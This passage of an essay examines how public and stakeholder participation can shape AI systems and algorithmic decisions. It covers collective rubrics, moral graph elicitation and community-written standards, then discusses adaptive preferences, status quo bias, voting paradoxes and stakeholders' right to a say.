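A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average counts for 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 also counts for 10, because other participants never saw it. This keeps unusual ideas in the data, but nobody else has had the chance to object to them.

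In a follow-up, 982 participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. The criteria therefore capture part of what people want, and they worked for new participants as well as for those who had helped write them.

The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria for each request, which they warn often reflects the dominant views. One request comes from a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the criteria listed for it, the chatbot should avoid personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as others. A parent whose religion teaches otherwise would be unlikely to consider those two criteria compatible. Hitzig and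 colleagues offer the data for examining disagreements and say that a higher score is not always better.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what the models currently do. This fits the idea that a written principle can be slightly ahead of practice. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, but the public has no vote on them.

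### Asking which value is wiser

Most of these methods record what people want from a model now. In their 2024 paper *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed moral graph elicitation, a method for asking people directly about improvement.

A participant first reads a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one for advice about an abortion, and says how the chatbot should respond. A language model then interviews the participant to find the value behind that opinion. A value here is what someone pays attention to when making a choice they find meaningful, which is more specific than a word like "freedom" and less partisan than a slogan. Next, participants read about people who switched from one value to another in this kind of situation, and judge whether those people became wiser. If enough participants think so, the researchers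 draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. Together, the arrows form the moral graph, and the values the arrows lead to are the ones a model should follow in that situation.

Suppose 100 people consider how a chatbot should advise the parent of a teenager who has stopped going to school. Sixty favour setting firm rules, 30 favour finding out what is wrong, and 10 favour helping the teenager make a plan. A vote would choose firm rules. But suppose 70 people think that a parent who moves from setting rules to finding out what is wrong has become wiser, and 65 think the same of a parent who then moves to helping the teenager make a plan. The graph then leads to helping the teenager make a plan, which only 10 people had favoured.

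This answers the claim about missing insight better than a survey of preferences does, because a good idea can start with a few people and win over the rest. In the Polis experiment, by contrast, an idea needed wide support to be included at all, although in both cases people can vote for something they did not think of themselves.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. On abortion, values from women who had themselves sought advice about it often ranked highest, though nobody had given these women extra votes. A simple average would probably have given their contributions little weight.

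These results show that people accepted the process on subjects where they disagree strongly, but not that the winning values were wiser. The study also did not train a model to follow those values. A language model conducted the interviews and helped people put their values into words, so it may have made those values sound more alike, or more reasonable, than they were. Judgments about which values are wiser are also made at a particular time, and later participants might reverse them.

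### A billion users and no community

Sampling error is not the main difficulty in using a thousand people to represent a billion users. If a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people finds that half support a rule, the margin of error is about three percentage points, whether the population is a million or a billion.

Representing small groups is a bigger problem. A community that makes up one in a thousand users would have about one person in the sample, who could not outvote the others on a matter that only the community understands. Larger samples would help, but they would not give people a shared situation to discuss. For example, nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should be respectful, but whether it is respectful to correct a patient's mistaken belief depends on the patient, the illness and who else is looking after them.

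People also need to know something about a technology before they can make useful proposals, as the Norwegian metalworkers found in 1970. The Polis experiment therefore excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Schneiders and colleagues instead began their public workshops with an introduction to AI, but worried that their choice of examples would nudge participants towards the researchers' own views. A union group that meets twice a week has time to learn more than such an introduction covers, unlike someone who spends an hour on a website.

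In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Harini Suresh and colleagues argue that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model that is meant to work for everyone. They propose moving most participation closer to where people use the model, and they describe three layers. The "foundation" is the general-purpose model. The "subfloor" above it covers a particular field, such as medicine, and is where the people concerned develop shared data, standards and rules. The "surface" is a single application, such as a tool that one hospital uses to summarise patients' notes.

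At the subfloor level, patients and nurses could discuss what any medical summary must never leave out, and each hospital could then reuse their work instead of starting again. Participants would also be discussing a question they know something about. Suresh and colleagues illustrate the idea with examples from clinical care, financial services and journalism, but do not test whether it works.

### Guide canes, snake boats and encyclopedias

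Two studies from 2026 come close to testing the proposal. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) studied how AI-generated pictures should show objects that matter to blind and partially sighted people in the UK and to residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The objects included the guide cane, Kerala's snake boats and a Tamil drum called the mridangam.

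In hour-long online workshops, people described how a picture should and should not show each object. The researchers turned their answers into scoring rubrics and explored whether a language model that can read images could apply them automatically. This work belongs on the subfloor because a rubric can score pictures from any image generator.

The participants had daily experience with the object, which a sample of the general public lacks. Someone who uses a guide cane knows how it is held and what a wrong picture would suggest about its user. Besides describing existing pictures, the participants also said how they wanted other people to see their culture.

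Automatic scoring brings back an old problem, because a model trained mainly on Western images may be a poor judge of pictures from elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues point this out, and they found several limitations when they tried such judges. A clear rubric cannot help much if the model applying it does not recognise the object. The researchers also chose the communities and objects themselves, partly because members of their team belonged to these groups. A rubric only measures pictures, so a company still has to decide to improve its image generator.

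An encyclopedia has more control over its own product. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) worked with the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia that was designing an interface based on a language model. Their paper, *Editorial Alignment*, criticises much public input to AI for merely "sourcing" values, where developers collect people's answers and combine them mathematically but give those people no further say.

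The editors instead took part in two workshops. One was a future workshop, which moves from complaints through fantasy to plans. Before the other, each editor worked alone on text that a language model had written, which the group then discussed. Much of what editors know is tacit, so reacting to real text brought out standards that an interview might have missed. The result was a written "editorial standard" for the system's output, which the editors can keep revising.

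This is participation on the surface, and it resembles the newspaper project UTOPIA in that the community is small, its members share a craft, and they work for the institution that will run the system. It avoids the snapshot problem better than a survey does, because the same people can change the standard when the system does something unexpected. Other encyclopedias could adopt the standard, which would make it part of the subfloor.

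But the workshops involved editors and not the students and other readers who will use the interface. Editors also have a stake in the outcome, because AI threatens to take over part of their job. A standard they wrote may protect accuracy, their own role, or both. The study mainly produced a method and a document, so it is better evidence that editors can state what they want than that readers will get better answers.

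Both studies support the claim that people can contribute more when asked about something they know, but neither gives them much power over the underlying model. Enni and colleagues note that building a competitive language model from scratch is too expensive for all but the richest organisations, so an encyclopedia has to start with a model that already reflects its developer's values and try to adjust it.

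The developer decides how far such adjustments can go. OpenAI's Model Spec lets businesses that build on its models change defaults such as tone, length and point of view, but no business or user can override its hard rules. These rules exist mainly to prevent serious harm, so letting every local group rewrite them would be dangerous. They also apply to all the communities. OpenAI says that higher-ranking rules in the Spec are less likely to change in response to public input.

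## Are stakeholders a reliable guide to improvement?

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam and the people OpenAI surveyed had little power over the result. Giving them more power would improve a system only if they know, or can work out, what would be better. Zhu and colleagues mostly assume that stakeholders do. But people form their wishes under existing arrangements, so those wishes may carry over the arrangements' faults, much as old records do.

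### Wanting only what seems possible

In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what he called adaptive preferences. People have an adaptive preference if they stop wanting something because they can't get it, without deciding to stop. Elster was criticizing the view that the best policy is the one that satisfies people's wants. On that view, a government that keeps the grapes out of reach does the fox no harm, because the fox no longer wants them.

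The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. A model trained on these answers to allocate medical care would give priority to the widowers.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They told her they had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to question those conditions. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

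A college could make the same mistake as a government that had surveyed these women too early. Suppose it has never explained its rejections and asks applicants what they would like to change. Few ask for explanations, because no college they know of gives any. The college concludes that applicants don't want explanations and continues to give none.

Asking more people does not solve this, because combining judgments removes noise but keeps the bias they share, as it did with Goldberg's psychologists. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if adaptation lowers each voter's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 16%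 of the time.

But a modest request isn't always a sign of adaptation. The San Francisco mother who ranked the nearest school first because she had no transport may have wanted a different school all along. If so, she could name it when a designer asked which school she would choose with a bus available. Someone whose preferences have adapted might still name the nearest school. Hardship does not always make people content with little, since the parents in the American child welfare study made many ambitious demands.

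### Preferring what is already there

People also tend to favour an option simply because it is the current one, which psychologists call status quo bias. In an experiment published in 1989, the economist Jack Knetsch gave one group of students a coffee mug and later offered to swap it for a bar of chocolate. A second group got the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third group chose between the two items.

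| Starting point | Ended with the mug | Ended with the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Given a mug | 89% | 11% |
| Given chocolate | 10% | 90% |
| Given neither | 56% | 44% |

If people had chosen only by taste, the three rows should have looked similar. In later experiments, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found that the effect can disappear when the procedure changes, for example when the experimenter no longer presents the first item as a gift. So the size of the bias depends a good deal on how the choice is presented.

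A survey of Californian electricity customers in the early 1990s (Hartman, Doane and Woo) found a similar pattern in a real service. About 60% of customers with reliable power and 58% of those with frequent cuts preferred the combination of price and reliability they already had. Only about 6% of each group preferred the other group's combination. Some of this preference for the status quo may have been sensible, since people with frequent cuts may have bought lamps and changed their routines. Still, a company that asked its customers what to improve would have heard opposite answers from the two groups, each close to the service that group already had.

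The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check called the reversal test. Suppose a college's assessors oppose making interviews longer. The designer can ask them whether interviews should be shorter. If they oppose that too, they need a reason to think the present 20 minutes is the best length. They may have one, such as a timetable built around 20-minute slots, but if not, they are probably used to the current length.

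### Whose values, and which ones?

A wish can be free of these distortions and still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues count whatever people consider important as a value, and they use the word interchangeably with motivations, perspectives, needs and interests. By this definition, an assessor's wish for quick-to-read forms is as much a value as an applicant's wish for a fair hearing. Counting how many people hold each value doesn't show which matters more, because we can't derive what ought to matter from what people happen to value.

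The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits made this objection to value-sensitive design in general. She argued that it has no method for telling "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, agree and want designers to add an explicit ethical theory. They consider three kinds:

- Top-down theories apply one general principle, such as maximising happiness. Jacobs and Huldtgren think such principles are often too abstract to settle a practical question.
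- Bottom-up approaches compare a new case with cases whose answers seem clear. But somebody needs a principle to say which similarities matter.
- Mid-level theories use a few principles, such as respect for autonomy, that people can share even if they disagree about the foundations of ethics.

They recommend mid-level principles. Designers make each principle more specific until they can act on it. For the invented college, "respect applicants' autonomy" might become "tell applicants that software will score their filmed interview, and let them choose a live one instead". If two principles conflict, the designers have to weigh them against each other.

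Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people weigh principles differently and it is unclear how to justify one weighting over another. They also let designers choose their own theory, so a team that likes filmed interviews could pick principles that permit them. The people who draw up mid-level principles often start from considered moral judgments. Using an ethical theory therefore still depends on human judgment, but it makes people compare their judgments and give reasons for them.

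Other critics worry that designers already have too much authority. Friedman and colleagues published a list of values that technology often affects, including privacy, autonomy, courtesy and calmness. Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected in 2009 that such lists can make it harder to discover what people in a particular place care about. The Swiss employees, for example, wanted "digital independence" from a stress-management tool, a value the researchers had not included in advance.

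Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next steps for value sensitive design*, argue that value sensitive design "overclaims", though Borning had helped to develop it. They recommend softening its position on universal values, putting lists of values in context, and making the voices of both participants and researchers clearer in published studies. A reader can more easily challenge the claim that privacy matters most in a given case when it is presented as the researchers' own view.

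Sen and Nussbaum disagree in much the same way. Both want governments to look at people's capabilities, what they are really able to do and be, instead of how satisfied they say they are. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, note that Nussbaum wants a definite list of capabilities in every country's constitution, while Sen is usually understood to want each group to choose and weigh its own. Proposals to repair value-sensitive design differ in the same way. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* builds on Nussbaum's theory, while *Refining Value Sensitive Design* favours a fair procedure based on Sen's.

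Officials with a fixed list would have known that the women in Andhra Pradesh needed clean water, even before the women complained. But whoever writes the list may leave out something important. Participants in an open procedure can add it, unless they have already adapted to going without it.

### Friedman's reply

Friedman and Hendry call both kinds of criticism understandable. Their newer definition of values emphasises ethics but leaves the details to each project. For example, one researcher has combined the method with the ethics of care, and another with the theory of just war. Designers who start from the values of a particular culture or community have to explain the moral basis for those values.

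They also defend having a list of values, though they admit that any list will be incomplete and may favour people whose values are on it. Without one, they argue, every team would start from scratch, and values would be easier to leave out of a project. Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021), in *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*, compare the method to a compass, which helps designers find a direction without prescribing each step. They warn that overly specific instructions may not suit the situation and could do more harm than good.

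This is a good reply to anyone who wants the method's founders to choose one moral theory for every project. It helps less when a team's assessors and applicants want different things, because the team still has to decide whose claim is stronger. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* goes further by requiring designers to examine whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable, as well as whether people will accept the finished design. A team that does this can publish its principles before consulting anyone, so that stakeholders can argue with them.

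### When stakeholders disagree

Zhu and colleagues list conflicts between values as an unsolved problem with their method. They point out that personalised algorithms will not help when a decision affects a whole group. A college, for example, can't run a separate admissions policy for every applicant.

Voting may not settle the matter either. Suppose the college can afford one improvement, and three equally large groups rank the options as follows.

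| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Written reasons | Trial classes | Training for assessors |
| Teachers | Trial classes | Training for assessors | Written reasons |
| Assessors | Training for assessors | Written reasons | Trial classes |

Two of the three groups prefer written reasons to trial classes, two prefer trial classes to training, and two prefer training to written reasons, so whatever the college chooses, a majority would prefer something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent order while meeting three modest conditions: (1) it follows unanimous preferences, (2) it compares any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and (3) it does not let one person dictate the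 result. The Borda rule used by the Pittsburgh food charity's system breaks the second condition, which is why removing the school club could change the winner.

A new design can sometimes reduce the conflict. Some office video systems show colleagues a blurred picture that reveals whether someone is at their desk but hides the details. Friedman and colleagues use this compromise to show how technology can shift the balance between one person's privacy and the group's wish to know who is around. They also describe a notification system without such a compromise, in which one person's wish for privacy always overrides other people's wish for information, however many people would prefer otherwise.

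A small minority may need that kind of protection. Suppose ten of the college's 2,000 applicants are blind, and dropping the version of the form that works with screen readers would let everyone else get a decision a week earlier. Most applicants might vote to drop it. The value dams method, which removes options that enough people strongly oppose, would not protect the blind applicants if the threshold were 10%, because they are only 0.5% of the total. The college needs a rule that every applicant must be able to apply, whatever the survey results. Only a moral argument can justify that rule, so Jacobs and Huldtgren are right that designers need more than stakeholders' answers.

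### People who are not in the room

Friedman and Hendry admit that it is hard to say whom a technology will significantly affect. Their definition of stakeholders can include future generations and other species. One of their examples is a student's unborn child, who may one day be curious about the photographs her parent posted on Facebook.

Whoever runs a project usually decides who counts as a stakeholder. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) found this in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, based on 56 publications and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners. One interviewee called the ideal of full participation "an absurd argument", because a person who helped to make every decision would have no time for anything else. Projects therefore often used stand-ins. In one, teachers helped to design educational AI for children by trying to think like imaginary children.

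Teachers know a lot about how children learn, but they may want software that keeps a class quiet. A child could say the software is boring. Younger children and babies can't give such feedback, and in child protection the adults who speak for them may have opposing interests. A parent wants to keep her child, and an agency wants to avoid blame if the child is hurt. Adults who grew up in foster care can describe what it was like, but they remember the system as it was years ago.

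Outsiders are easy to miss because past decisions often determine who is available to ask. A college that surveys its students hears only from people it admitted. If it also asks rejected applicants, it still misses those who never applied because they assumed they had no chance. This resembles the selective labels problem, except that the college is missing opinions instead of outcomes.

Nobody can ask people who don't exist yet what they want. A representative can argue more confidently for things future people will almost certainly need, such as clean air, than for their tastes or their views on privacy. Designers can also make a system easy to change or remove, so that later users are not stuck with earlier guesses about what they would want.

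### Better than the record alone

The best defence of participation is that it needn't be infallible. Zhu and colleagues follow the motto "Progress not Perfect" and cite Sen, who argues in *The Idea of Justice* that we can compare two policies without describing a perfectly just society. Similarly, we can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing that Everest is the tallest. A college needs to know only whether consulting people would work better than relying on its files.

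It often would, because stakeholders and records tend to have different errors. Medical examinations could have found illnesses that the widows near Calcutta did not report. The repair workers in Örebro knew about the time they wasted looking for tools, which management's timings did not show. But the defence works only if the college adds what people say to its other evidence. If it ignored good data on which students pass the course because survey respondents favoured another policy, consulting people could make its decisions worse.

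Participation can also change what people want, so adaptive preferences do less damage to a good workshop than to a survey. The women in Andhra Pradesh asked for clean water once they had reason to think their lives could be different. Delgado and colleagues contrast polls, which combine the preferences people already have, with deliberation, in which people offer evidence and may change their minds. *Values-led Participatory Design as a pursuit of meaningful alternatives* uses a case study to show how designers and participants can work together towards new possibilities. A prototype helps in a similar way, since people who have tried a trial class can compare it with the existing interview.

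Designers may steer participants towards what the designers already wanted. Whoever chooses the examples, experts and prototype has a lot of influence over the conclusion. Participants are better protected if they can call their own experts, hear from opponents of the project, and reconsider their answers some weeks later. If they still support the change after learning how the designers influenced them, there is less reason to suspect manipulation.

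### A right to a say

People may also have a right to take part in decisions that affect them. Friedman and Hendry say that involving stakeholders gives them dignity and moral standing. Evidence that stakeholders are often wrong does not refute this argument.

A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right that it would help. In their work on web browsers, Friedman and colleagues set out five conditions for informed consent, none of which requires the person to choose well: the person must receive the relevant information, understand it, be free from pressure, be capable of deciding, and have a clear chance to agree or refuse.

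The comparison has limits, because an operation mainly affects the patient, while an admissions policy affects thousands of people. If every applicant could veto it, the college could never have a policy. A right to a say in a shared decision might instead mean a hearing, an explanation, an appeal or a vote. These give people very different amounts of power, and the general principle does not determine which a college owes its applicants.

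The arguments from rights and from knowledge also lead to different projects. If a college wants only knowledge, it can interview the best-informed people and stop when it no longer learns anything new. It could even replace them with a sufficiently accurate preference model. But if applicants have a right to a say, a perfect prediction of their votes would not substitute for letting them vote, just as reliable polls would not justify canceling an election.

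Zhu and colleagues' claim about missing insight depends on what stakeholders know, so appealing to stakeholders' rights can't support it. A college that already knew the best admissions policy might still owe applicants a hearing, but it would learn nothing about that policy by consulting them.
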